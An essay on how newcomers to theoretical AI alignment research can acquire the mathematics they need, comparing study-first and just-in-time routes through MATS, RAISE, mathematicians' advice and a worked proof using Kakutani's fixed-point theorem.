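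Before the week began, each participant trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. They then had to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian of its loss, or analyse a related matrix that describes how the network's outputs respond to its weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in the directions given by the eigenvectors.

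A model with only two weights, a and b, and a loss of (a + b − 1)² has a Hessian whose four entries are all 2 and whose eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 corresponds to raising both weights together, where the loss curves steeply, and 0 corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which doesn't change the loss. A student who has just learned about eigenvalues can work this out by hand. But even a small network for reading digits can have 100,000 weights, and its Hessian has ten billion entries. She would need to know that she can find the largest eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by well-chosen vectors, without writing it out, which a first course often doesn't teach.

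Rohan and some of the others found the exercise very difficult, and Rohan didn't get far. Two days later the group ran more experiments and drew graphs to work out what they had measured. Rohan got stuck again, and concluded that good alignment research might require this kind of skill and that it was worth seriously considering how to improve at it.

According to advocates of just-in-time learning, this is how people should find out what to study. But the next week's workshops were about writing, so the participants had no time in the programme to learn the mathematics they had found they lacked. Wentworth later recorded a series of lectures on applied linear algebra, too late for that group, though its confusions had helped him decide what to cover. In a comment on Rohan's account, he said that the second and third lectures were particularly relevant to the parts people had found difficult.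 Later students therefore benefited from the group's failed attempt, whereas in laboratory experiments on teaching after a struggle, the people who struggle also get the lesson.

Nobody has reported whether the lectures helped. Wentworth thought many of the exercises needed more time than he gave them, so some participants might have done the calculation with another week and a textbook.

### A definition without a claim

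In the fourth week, the participants tried to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, which Rohan found useful and fun. Three days later they had to make a conjecture about a concept of this kind and prove it. Wentworth considered this the only workshop he had really run badly, apart from allowing too little time. Many people turned an intuitive idea into a definition but didn't claim that anything followed from it. He thought he should have stressed that a conjecture usually needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive from them.

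For example, a group might define a boundary as what carries all the influence between a system's inside and its outside. More exactly, someone who knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The group might then conjecture that the inside can't hold more information about the outside than the boundary can carry. If the boundary is a switch with two positions, that is at most one bit, or the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is true, and the proof is in information theory textbooks under the name "data processing inequality". A participant could look it up, but she would have no reason to until she had made the claim.

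Rohan couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture and used a statement that didn't really make sense, but was excited by the exercise and wanted to try it again. Rohan's difficulty looks more like a lack of mathematical maturity than a gap in any one subject. People who have written many proofs are used to asking what follows from a definition. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people selected differently, who needed quite different help.

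The writing week included a better-timed prompt to learn some mathematics. Participants chose a mathematical idea that they didn't yet understand, even though they knew what all the words meant. They had a few days to learn it and draft an explanation for other people. Rohan thought this was a very good prompt and soon had several topics in mind, but chose transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Learning about them took most of the time, and Rohan never finished the explanation.

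### What Wentworth counted as the main success

Near the end of the summer programme, Wentworth said its biggest success so far had been helping participants abandon bad ideas faster. He had the impression that most newcomers to alignment start with one of the same few ideas and take about five years to begin working on something plausibly useful. He thought the programme had saved the median participant about three of those years, but called this impression very tentative and subjective.

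Several exercises had this purpose. In one, about 15 people together wrote a huge nested list of alignment strategies, how each could fail, possible repairs, and how those could fail. Many complained that it was unmanageable. Wentworth wanted them to notice the obstacles that kept recurring, so that they wouldn't waste years on less important problems. On two other days they practised predicting what he would say about an idea, and on a third day they practised predicting what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, would say.

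Some of the improvement Wentworth saw may have been agreement with him, because he judged participants by their project ideas after training them to anticipate his objections. One commenter thought the field had probably suffered from too many people imitating a crude version of Yudkowsky's thinking. Wentworth replied that participants seemed to keep his views separate from their own. When he disagreed with one of them, the participant would sometimes say they had expected exactly that response.

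If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports choosing a problem before choosing a reading list. Someone who changes problems after a year may find that she has studied the wrong mathematics, and Turner later wished he had changed problems sooner. Wentworth's preparation was also a slow way to learn which problems matter. He had worked on problems related to agents for about five years before turning to alignment, and he thought this had saved him only three or four years of wrong turns. He valued that background for other reasons but didn't recommend it to newcomers as a way to save time.

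Thomas Larsen, who took part in the summer programme under Wentworth, says on the MATS home page that it helped him build his alignment skills more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. Without the programme, he would have studied infra-Bayesianism on his own, because he liked mathematics and had no view yet about which parts of alignment were important. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents whose uncertainty doesn't fit into a single probability distribution. Such an agent might allow the chance of rain to be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and choose the plan that does best in the worst case.

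Larsen is comparing the programme with something he didn't do, so the factor of three is a guess, and MATS chose to publish it. He is also talking about alignment in general, so he may have learned less mathematics at MATS than he would have alone. He says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the problem, which agrees with what Wentworth thought the programme had done best, though the two accounts aren't independent. After a second period at MATS under Soares, Larsen worked at MIRI and then founded an organisation that campaigned on AI policy.

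### Whom MATS admits, and what it measures

When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative invited applications to MATS for the summer of 2022, its ideal applicant knew the field about as well as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Applicants also had to answer questions set by the mentor they wanted to work with. By the winter of 2023–24, the ideal applicant also had postgraduate-level experience of technical research in a field such as mathematics or physics, though some mentors accepted engineering experience instead. MATS encouraged people who didn't meet these criteria to apply anyway, and admitted 63 of the 429 applicants.

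MATS says that its median participant is a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% are undergraduates. Mentors mostly choose people who already have strong technical skills, so the newcomer with a year of savings would probably not get in. Most participants learned a good deal of mathematics in ordinary degrees before applying, so their success doesn't show that people can do without it.

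One mentor asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and why they preferred it. Such a system combines gradual change, sudden switches and chance, like a room whose thermostat turns the heating on and off and whose boiler sometimes fails. Someone new to the term could find one definition in an evening, but would need to compare several to have a favourite. Another mentor, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open research problem and show how far they got. Both tasks filter out unprepared people, but applicants who attempt the second also find out what they would need to learn.

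MATS measured programming more carefully than mathematics. For the winter programme, it paid for some applicants to take standard coding tests. Of the people it accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Its reports on that programme and the previous one describe no similar test of mathematics.

MATS also surveyed participants on the "depth" of their technical skills. Their average self-rating rose by 1.53 points on a ten-point scale over the winter programme. Halfway through, mentors gave them an average of 7.4, on a scale where 5 meant average for a researcher in the area. Either MATS had selected very well or the mentors were generous. The question covered mathematical ability for people doing pure theory and skill with software tools for people studying neural networks, and the report doesn't separate the two. Over half of the final presentations were about interpretability,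 which studies what happens inside AI models, so the averages are weak evidence about theorists.

MATS wants its participants to have breadth, which it defines to include a large "toolbox" of useful theorems from different fields. Participants' ratings of their own breadth rose by 1.93 points, but the survey measured this by asking how well they understood the research plans of the main alignment organisations. A participant could move from 4 to 8 without learning any theorems, so the rise isn't evidence for wide mathematical study.

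### What the programme taught

In the summer of 2023, MATS participants began with a month online that included four discussions based on Alignment 201, an overview course on alignment research. About a quarter attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told participants to treat the course as a low priority. That winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, and about half the participants would have preferred fewer. One thought it would have been much more useful to read technical material that people may not make the effort to understand without a push.

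Participants preferred to learn from their mentors and projects. One participant in the summer of 2023 said that doing real research saved them from guessing which skills mattered, because they improved the ones they used. Another listed advanced linear algebra first among the things their mentor had helped with. These comments support learning on demand, provided someone is there to answer questions. But a participant who finished the winter programme still listed theoretical computer science, reinforcement learning and mathematics among the obstacles to a career in the field.

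In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Roman Leventov argued that MATS should add seminars on the philosophy of science, research methods and research strategy. He didn't ask for mathematics, but his argument also applies to it. He wrote that university students absorb good habits from supervisors over several years, and even that seemed to him unreliable. A fellowship lasts only a few months, so he thought it should teach such things directly. He also thought that aspiring alignment researchers were spending time on machine-learning courses when they should pay much more attention to cognitive science.

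Leventov says he debated Ryan Kidd, who directed MATS, in the comments. Kidd answered that MATS already held workshops on research strategy and planned more. He described its "T-model of research", in which people first explore widely and collect tools, then go deeply into one question. In this model they also learn to develop original ideas by methods such as backchaining. MATS didn't want to add ethical naturalism, one of the topics Leventov had suggested, because participants' own study for their projects seemed more useful. Mentors had the final say over projects and any training specific to their stream.

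This leaves the mentor to teach any missing mathematics. Participants whose mentor knows the subject and has time may learn it faster than they would from a book, but in the winter programme the median participant's mentor spent only two hours a week communicating with them. If the mentor spends one of those hours explaining eigenvalues, only one is left that week to discuss the research.

### Courses that teach the prerequisites first

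RAISE, a volunteer project to create an online course in AI safety, took the opposite approach. A bachelor's student in the Netherlands started it because many smart people he knew wanted to do the research and seemed to lack a good way to learn. In *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong*, Toon, Veerle and colleagues announced modules that directed readers to textbook material on logic, set theory, probability and computability. They hoped to teach 80% of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree with 20% of the material. Each module ended with exercises for readers to check whether they already knew the subject.

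RAISE also published lessons on alignment research itself. One track, lasting about ten weeks, explained inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour. A four-week track covered a proposal for training AI systems by repeatedly combining and copying weaker ones. The organisers recommended spending a full day a week on each track.

In *RAISE post-mortem*, the founder explains what went wrong. More than 80 people volunteered, but most didn't turn up consistently, and for about a year he spent nearly all his time on overheads such as fundraising. The project then moved to cheap shared accommodation and grew to about four full-time workers. After roughly two years of work, one major research organisation stopped its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund rejected an application. The funders told him they liked the aim but didn't think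 the course was coming together. An insider also told him that the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers. RAISE stopped operating in June 2019.

In 2021 he added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* comparing the project with AGI Safety Fundamentals, which looked likely to succeed. He thought the main difference was that the newer course used existing materials, and he was perplexed that nobody at RAISE had thought of this. But RAISE's prerequisites modules did use existing textbooks, so his explanation better fits the alignment lessons, where the team had to write much of the material itself.

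Other people doubted that a prerequisites course was needed. One researcher pointed out that courses that build mathematical maturity already exist. He or she considered mathematical thinking extremely useful but most mathematical knowledge much less so, even for research like MIRI's. Another commenter saw plenty of material on logic and computability but little on how to combine them in agent foundations or how to find the right question, and a list of textbook chapters doesn't help with that. One person thought the team seemed to have no alignment research experience and had therefore chosen to teach obvious things instead of useful ones. Another thought the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project.

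None of this shows that studying prerequisites first fails. RAISE closed for lack of money and confidence before anyone could see what its students went on to do. One forum user later wrote that it shut down because a study of the course found no significant improvement, but the founder's account doesn't mention a study.

The six-week course in learning theory was less ambitious. Gergely and Kōshin assumed the proficiency of a mathematics major, so they didn't have to teach the equivalent of a degree. Applicants had to answer a set of entry questions, so anyone who couldn't would find out before giving up six weeks. Those admitted had to commit to every lecture, discussion and problem set. The organisers advertised the course with a different set of questions, which Gergely had written for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024 and which had given them the idea for the course. Prospective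 students could therefore see what the mathematics was for before they agreed to study it.

### Theory at MATS in 2026

By 2026 MATS had trained over 527 researchers. The program lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, and had a separate theory track, which MATS described as foundational research on the mathematics and philosophy of agency, alignment and safe reasoning. The track's short description didn't mention any required courses or degree. Fellows got a mentor, a research manager, seminars and guest lectures, but the list of benefits included no mathematics course. They also got $2,000 a week to spend on computing. A theorist who mostly proves theorems may have little use for that, and the same money would pay for 20 hours of tutoring a week at $100 an hour.

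Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS says it admits over 80% of them. With the extension, a fellow has about nine to fifteen months, roughly the year Wentworth said he needed. MATS intends this time for research, but a fellow who discovered in the second week that she didn't know enough linear algebra could spare a month to learn it, which Rohan's group couldn't do.

No programme is known to have compared the two orders of study. MATS has changed its teaching several times, but it also changed its mentors, offices and stipends, so a better cohort wouldn't show which change had helped. A mentor could run a cleaner test by giving Wentworth's lectures to half a stream before the Hessian exercise and to the other half after a first attempt, then setting everyone a new problem. With 12 people, though, the result would mean little. If four of the six in one group solved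 the new problem and two of the six in the other, a gap at least that large in the first group's favour would occur by chance about 28% of the time even if the order made no difference. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, the mentor would need about 70 people, more than MATS admitted to all its streams together in winter 2023–24.

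## Advice from mathematicians and theory mentors

Universities have far more experience than MATS in training researchers, and in an established subject they know which courses a student will need. Even so, mathematicians disagree about when students should start research. They base their advice on teaching, supervising and their own careers, and none of the mathematicians cited below reports having compared students who took different routes.

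### Algebra and analysis first

In *School FAQs*, Evan Chen tells high-school students who ask about doing mathematical research that he thinks it makes no sense until they have completed abstract and linear algebra and real and complex analysis, which he calls the bare minimum. He suspects that many of them want to have done research more than they want to do it. He also quotes an estimate from Euler Circle, a mathematics programme for high-school students, that an exceptional student should expect to spend about 1,000 hours over two years to have a reasonable chance of producing a publishable paper. That is about ten hours a week, and twice the time Soares spent on his textbooks. But Chen makes exceptions for good research programmes, and says students can learn new subjects alongside a project.

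Chen's minimum includes abstract algebra and real analysis, two of the introductory courses that Wentworth tells people to skip. Chen also advises students who can already write proofs to avoid the usual courses in linear algebra and multivariable calculus, while Wentworth keeps both subjects. They disagree because Chen chooses subjects that later mathematics courses build on, while Wentworth chooses subjects that help him model the world. Chen says his advice isn't for people who want mathematics for physics or engineering. An alignment theorist may need mathematics for both purposes, so she can't choose her courses just from the advice to "learn the fundamentals first".

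### Reaching ahead and filling in

Ravi Vakil, an algebraic geometer at Stanford, gives doctoral students advice that sounds like the opposite. In a passage Andy Matuschak quotes in *How does understanding happen?*, Vakil says that there is too much mathematics for anyone to learn systematically, and that students who wait to master one topic before moving on will never get anywhere. He describes going to talks and hearing words whose definitions he wasn't sure of. A listener can eventually use such a word in a correct sentence, then in an interesting question, and only later learns exactly what it means. By then she has "tendrils of knowledge" extending far beyond what she knows well, and Vakil says that backfilling from them is much easier than learning "forwards".

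The word "compact" shows how this can work. A student hears in several talks that an agent has a best option because its set of options is compact. Even without knowing the definition, she can usefully ask whether the options in her own problem form a compact set. Suppose an agent picks a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and its score is that number. It has no best option, because a slightly larger number is always available. If it may also pick 1, then 1 is its best option. She might conclude that a set is compact when it is bounded and includes its edges, which is true on a line or in a plane.

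Now suppose the agent divides an hour among infinitely many tasks, and task n yields 1 − 1/n points an hour. By the usual measure of distance, the set of possible divisions is bounded and includes its edges. But no division is best, because moving time to a later task always earns more points. Vakil warns that backfilling is necessary for this kind of reason. He says students may use fancy words they can't define, but should feel a pang of guilt when they do.

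Vakil also has a stiff entry requirement. In *For potential Ph.D. students*, he says that before he takes on a student, she should have done most of the exercises in either his own course notes or Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook, and be able to explain them on demand. He tells students not to do this alone and offers to talk them through it.

Much of the difference between Chen and Vakil therefore comes from their audiences. Anyone who meets Vakil's requirement will have passed Chen's minimum, so the same person could follow Chen at 16 and Vakil at 23. Terence Tao describes the change between those ages in *There's more to mathematics than grades and exams and methods*. He says undergraduates must practise some theory and technique, much as musicians do drills. His examples include manipulating matrix equations, understanding abstract definitions and setting up a proof by induction.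 In graduate school they have to drop or revise many of their study habits. Vakil's explanation is that a good undergraduate tries to learn everything in a course flawlessly, but a researcher who tried to learn everything relevant to an important problem would read for years.

Chen and Vakil both start from the fact that there is far more mathematics than a student has time to learn, but they still draw different conclusions. Chen concludes that a beginner should get on with learning it, and Vakil that a student shouldn't wait to finish one topic before looking at the next. Waiting also matters less for Chen's readers. A high-school student who puts off research until she is 20 loses very little, while a doctoral student has only a few years to write a thesis. A newcomer to alignment with some calculus and a year of savings is in an awkward position, because she knows about as much mathematics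 as Chen's readers but has less time than Vakil's.

### The physicist's skyscraper

Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel Prize-winning theoretical physicist, is stricter than anyone at MIRI was. In *How to become a GOOD Theoretical Physicist*, his guide for people studying in their own time, he lists the subjects they must study and warns that "Any omission will be punished: failure." The list runs from *Primary Mathematics*, beginning with the natural numbers, to superstring theory. He compares physics to a skyscraper and tells readers to reconstruct the foundations themselves before building on them. Students at his university need at least five years of intense study to cover all this, and he asks readers not to send him their alternative theories until they have finished.

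He gets a lot of mail from amateurs who think they have solved the great problems of physics, and he says they have no idea how physicists solve problems today. The letter writers failed, but we can't tell from their letters whether five years of textbooks would have helped them. And researchers who succeeded despite gaps in their education had no reason to write to him.

't Hooft is much less strict about order. He says his list is only approximately in sequence. In an older version, *HOW to BECOME a GOOD THEORETICAL PHYSICIST*, he tells readers they needn't finish the opening mathematics before going on, as long as they return to what they skipped. So the text that makes the strongest case for studying everything first also allows backfilling.

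The older version also includes a letter from someone halfway through the list, who asked whether anyone had got a permanent research post by studying alone without a degree. 't Hooft replied that they shouldn't wait to finish the self-study before having their abilities tested. He often met people who had got stuck and needed teachers and peers to get past the obstacle, and he had never met anyone who had done the entire study without guidance. Another correspondent knew of one case that came close, a painter with no undergraduate degree who taught himself physics and got into Imperial College London on the strength of his original work.

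On his home page, 't Hooft calls his list complete and every topic on it mandatory. He can say this because physicists know which mathematics their theories use. Einstein formulated general relativity using curved geometry, so anyone who studies the theory needs that geometry, whatever problem they later choose. MIRI's shorter list of courses lasted under two years, and a five-year list as strict as 't Hooft's would probably change before any alignment theorist finished it.

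### Looking things up in the middle of a problem

Mentors of theoretical alignment work give more advice about when to read than about what to read beforehand. Mark Xu based *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* mostly on conversations with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work. Xu describes a loop in which the theorist decides what she wants to happen in real cases, works out what that means in very simple ones, proposes an algorithm, and looks for a case where it fails.

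In one of Xu's simple cases, two cameras watch a diamond. Each camera shows the diamond if it is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The theorist wants to determine from an AI system's model of the scene whether the diamond is really there. Checking that both cameras show it isn't enough, because a thief could have taken the diamond and hacked both cameras. If a single hack affects both cameras, then each one shows the diamond if the diamond is there or the hack has happened. The diamond and the hack play exactly the same role in this description, so the theorist can't tell from it which is which. Xu then asks what structure the simplified case has left out.

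A beginner can get this far with "and", "or" and "not". Xu also suggests making the two hacks strongly correlated, or making the diamond and the hacks all outputs of one complicated circuit. The beginner would need some probability for the first and might want complexity theory for the second. Each extension gives them a reason to learn more mathematics and a small case to try it on.

Xu supports this picture with Tao's storyline of how mathematicians solve a major problem, often over years or decades. They solve a toy case with one method, extend the method to a few more cases, and discover that it depends on a property they had hoped always held. They find counterexamples, take the simplest, and eventually give up on repairing the method. They realise only at the tenth step that this counterexample resembles a problem in another field. They read that field's literature, ask its experts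 for the latest thinking, and learn that a different method has worked there. They adapt it after much effort.

The mathematicians in Tao's storyline learn the second method just in time, but they already knew the first one when they started. By the tenth step, they can ask an expert whether anyone has dealt with one small, exact example, and the expert may be able to answer in a few minutes. That is a much better question than the one they began with, "What mathematics does this problem need?", which is nearly impossible to answer. The storyline leaves out how they notice the resemblance, which is again the problem of recognition.

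Tao offers a suggestion in *On requests for career advice*, an older page on his website. When mathematicians see someone solve an interesting problem with an unfamiliar tool, they should find the simplest case in which it does something non-trivial and compare the tool with those they already have. This prepares them to recall it when it could help. Wentworth's students practise on unsolved problems, whereas a learner following Tao's advice knows that the tool works and can check that she has understood why.

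Vakil relies more on luck, telling students to attend talks outside their subject. He passes on a story from the mathematician Mark Meckes, who found a doctoral thesis whose author thanked him for a talk that had supplied the final insight needed to settle a conjecture. Meckes had never heard of the conjecture and couldn't see the connection even after reading the relevant part of the thesis. A reading list or literature search wouldn't have produced that insight, but we can't tell from the story how many talks a student must attend for each one that helps.

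Xu is wary of exploring without a purpose. He advises theorists to ask what they hope to learn before starting a calculation, and would begin to worry after about three days on a single step of the loop. He wants to see concrete progress, in the form of examples or algorithms, over days and weeks. Xu doesn't discuss textbooks, but a month of set theory would not meet this standard.

One commenter objected that the advice would have kept Darwin off the Beagle, where he spent five years exploring more or less for fun. After Darwin noticed that species change, he spent about a year and a half more trying to work out why, and the answer came to him shortly after he read Malthus. This partly fits Tao's storyline, since Darwin took an idea from another subject while he had a problem in mind. But neither Darwin's example nor Tao's own experience fits Xu's timescale. Tao says months often pass with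 no visible progress on a problem, though he thinks ruling out bad approaches during those months is useful, and Xu would presumably count each one as progress. Another commenter asked whether "days or weeks" was right for complexity theory, or for alignment research unlike ARC's.

### When a subproblem calls for a textbook

*How To Choose A Subproblem*, an essay by a mentor at ARC, describes junior researchers the mentor supervised who had olympiad medals and top marks but had never worked on a problem for more than ten hours. They could solve 400 one-hour problems in a row but struggled with one 400-hour problem, because nobody had broken it into smaller problems for them. Tao similarly warns that olympiad training may be enough to finish individual steps of a research problem, but most of the work is reading, applying known techniques and trying special cases. Textbook exercises are also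 problems that someone else has already broken down.

The mentor's remedy is to separate a 20-hour piece from the large problem, then one-hour pieces from that. A researcher can simplify the question or the system it is about, or collect basic facts. Finding out what a paper says also counts as a piece. The essay also gives two signs that a researcher lacks background. If she needs several sentences to state her subproblem even to herself, she may not know the definitions that would shorten it. If the algebra of some family of functions keeps slowing her down, she can do a textbook problem set on it. A just-in-time learner can use both signs to decide what to study, but only once she has a problem to state.

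The mentor thinks people overestimate how often a deep dive into an attractive topic will help with the problem at hand. Early in a physics career, the mentor was convinced that understanding the Sakai-Sugimoto model would solve all their problems, but it has never helped. Quick checks are more worthwhile, because occasionally one would have saved a month. Suppose a fact takes 15 minutes to look up and has a 2% chance of saving 160 hours. On average, looking it up saves over three hours. A 40-hour deep dive would need a 25% chance of saving the same 160 hours just to make up for the time it takes. It might still help with a later project, and for that reason the mentor wants new researchers to go down some rabbit holes, provided they admit they are doing so.

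### Without agreed prerequisites

Tao's basic skills apply almost unchanged to alignment theory, since a theorist has to follow definitions and write proofs whichever problem she chooses. She may not need a list of university subjects to acquire them. Chen privately thinks that competition problems, which require little background, develop beginners' mathematical maturity better than college courses do. 't Hooft's list applies least, because no one can say which skipped subjects an alignment theorist will later need.

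Backfilling works for some of the terms a newcomer will hear in agent foundations. If she has been using "compact" loosely, she can look it up in any analysis textbook, but researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "agent". She can only try to write one herself, which is research, and she may do it badly if she has seen few good definitions.

Tao's storyline has a similar limit. The fields a theorist might borrow methods from are mostly settled and have textbooks and experts, so borrowing should work as well as it does in mathematics. But she can't recognise a counterexample until she knows exactly what she is claiming. UK AISI's problems about debate are already stated precisely enough for her to do this. For vaguer problems, she can sensibly begin with Xu's procedure of deciding what should happen in a few specific cases, which takes little mathematics.

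What a newcomer learns while working on a problem may also be less useful if her approach fails. The ARC mentor tells most researchers not to worry much about this, because the skills and results from a failed project usually help with the next one. According to the same essay, ARC is an exception because its work is so different from what others do that much of its researchers' skill would lose its value if the approach failed. A newcomer who learns mathematics only as such an approach requires it takes the same risk, which she could reduce with some reading outside her problem.

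## One theorem learned both ways

The two routes are easier to compare on one result than on a whole education. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász released an early draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper on self-reference. Its main proof is short, but it depends on a theorem that a student of logic might never study.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a language rich enough to describe its own sentences can't contain a predicate that picks out exactly the true ones. Otherwise someone could write the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), people usually respond by discussing truth in a separate language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false.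 But the second approach also leaves many harmless sentences about the language undefined. Christiano and his colleagues instead gave each sentence a probability and asked whether a language could contain its own probability function. They cared because an AI system that rewrites itself has to judge how far to trust its own reasoning.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2". Logicians can construct such sentences by giving every sentence a code number, and the diagonal lemma guarantees that G exists. Suppose an ideal reasoner assigns G a probability and knows what it has assigned. If it assigned 0.3, it knows that G is true and should have assigned 1. If it assigned 0.8, it knows that G is false and should have assigned 0.

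Let F(p) be the set of probabilities the reasoner could justify after noticing that it had assigned p. Then F(p) is {1} when p is below 1/2 and {0} when p is above 1/2. A fixed point of F is a number p that belongs to F(p), so the reasoner can keep it. Since 1 is not below 1/2 and 0 is not above it, the only possible fixed point is 1/2.

F's output at 1/2 depends on how precisely the reasoner knows its own probabilities. If it knows that p is exactly 1/2, then G is false and F(1/2) is {0}. F then has one output for each input and no fixed point. Nothing about G would justify creating a fixed point by setting the output at 1/2 to 1/2.

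Christiano and his colleagues therefore ask for slightly less self-knowledge. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. (The quotation marks stand for the code number of φ.) A reasoner that assigns G a probability of 1/2 is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 1/2. The principle no longer settles whether G is true, so any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed and F(1/2) is the whole interval [0, 1]. Since that interval contains 1/2, 1/2 is a fixed point, and it is the only one. The reasoner ends up with the odd but consistent opinion that there is a 50% chance its own probability for G is below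 1/2, by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

### Kakutani's theorem

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for maps that send points to sets. Let K be a non-empty set in n-dimensional space that is compact (here, bounded and including its boundary) and convex (containing the line segment between any two of its points). Let F send each point x of K to a non-empty convex subset F(x) of K. Suppose also that F has a closed graph. This means that if inputs x₁, x₂, … approach x, and outputs y₁, y₂, … taken from F(x₁), F(x₂), … approach y, then y belongs to F(x). Then F has a fixed point, which is a point x of K that belongs to F(x).

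The sentence G helps explain these conditions. When F(1/2) is {0}, the graph isn't closed, because the output stays at 1 as the inputs 0.49, 0.499 and so on approach 1/2, but 1 doesn't belong to F(1/2). Adding 1 gives F(1/2) = {0, 1}, which closes the graph, but {0, 1} isn't convex and there is still no fixed point. Filling in the numbers between 0 and 1 makes the set convex, and 1/2 becomes a fixed point. Compactness matters as well. On the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, the function (x + 1)/2 has no fixed point, because (x + 1)/2 equals x only when x is 1.

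One or two sentences can be handled without Kakutani's theorem, but the case of two starts to show where it becomes useful. Let G now be "the probability of H is below 1/2" and H be "the probability of G is above 1/2". If G has a probability above 1/2, H must have probability 1, which makes G false. If G has a probability below 1/2, H must have probability 0, which makes G true. The only stable solution is therefore to assign probability 1/2 to both sentences.

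This is the same calculation as for matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players may choose their moves at random.

### From two sentences to all of them

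The language in the draft has infinitely many sentences, and many of them mention the probabilities of others, so the reasoner has to assign all the probabilities together. The assignment must also be coherent. A model is a mathematical structure in which every sentence is either true or false. An assignment P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the models where φ is true.

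Christiano and his colleagues start from a consistent theory T, such as the usual axioms of set theory, that doesn't mention P. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give everything in T probability 1. A isn't empty, because T has a model, and putting all the probability on that model gives an assignment in A. A is convex, because taking a weighted average of two coherent assignments amounts to averaging their probability distributions over models in the same way.

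Compactness is harder to prove. An assignment has infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence, and in infinitely many dimensions a bounded set that includes its edges may not be compact, as with the agent that divided an hour among infinitely many tasks. The proof therefore uses a different notion of closeness, in which assignments approach a limit if the probability of each sentence approaches a limit. Under this definition, Tychonoff's theorem implies that the set of all lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact. A is a closed subset of that set, so it is also compact.

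The map f sends an assignment P′ to the set of members of A that describe P′ correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to the sentence a < P('φ') < b whenever P′(φ) lies between a and b. The set f(P′) is never empty, because the symbol P doesn't appear in T and a model can interpret it using the values from P′. It is also convex, because if two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them.

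To check that the graph is closed, suppose that P′₁, P′₂, … approach P′, that P₁, P₂, … approach P, and that each Pₙ belongs to f(P′ₙ). If P′(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does P′ₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Each such Pₙ gives the sentence a < P('φ') < b probability 1, so P does too. This step relies on the strict inequalities. If the principle allowed a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b instead, one could set both a and b to 1/2. The reasoner would then have to be certain that the original G had probability exactly 1/2, which would make G false.

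Kakutani's theorem, in a form that covers infinite-dimensional spaces, now guarantees that some assignment P belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly, as the reflection principle requires. The proof doesn't show how to compute P. Soares also notes, in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, that P can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle, because that would lead to a contradiction.

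Researchers still use this method. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) includes a proof that reflective oracles exist. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The proof again builds a map from points to sets and applies the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem. At each point, the old values either determine a new value or leave it free, much as F does for G.

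### Two ways to reach the proof

A reader who wants to check every step needs some of four subjects:

| Subject | What the proof uses |
|---|---|
| Logic | Code numbers for sentences, the diagonal lemma, theories and their models |
| Probability | Weights spread over models, mixtures, and martingales in one supporting proof |
| Analysis and topology | Limits, closed sets, compactness, Tychonoff's theorem |
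| Convexity and fixed points | Convex sets, maps from points to sets, Kakutani's theorem in infinite dimensions |

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. The draft uses one to prove that any assignment is coherent if it follows three simple rules.

On the textbook route, the newcomer might read Halmos on set theory, then one textbook each on logic, real analysis and topology (Munkres, for example). Soares's 500 hours got him through five books and parts of two others, so these four could easily take her 300 or 400 hours. She would then start the draft knowing what compactness is and why Tychonoff's theorem is true, and could probably check most of the proof in a day or two. But she might still have to look up Kakutani's theorem, since a first topology textbook often leaves it out.

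On the just-in-time route, she opens the draft first and works backwards from the name "Kakutani". She could start with a set of 13 slides by Pablo Beker for a mathematics course at the University of Warwick. Near the end he states Brouwer's theorem, that a continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. If f sends the interval from a to b into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at a and at most 0 at b. By the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 somewhere in the interval, where f(x) = x. Beker then introduces Kakutani's theorem as a generalisation.

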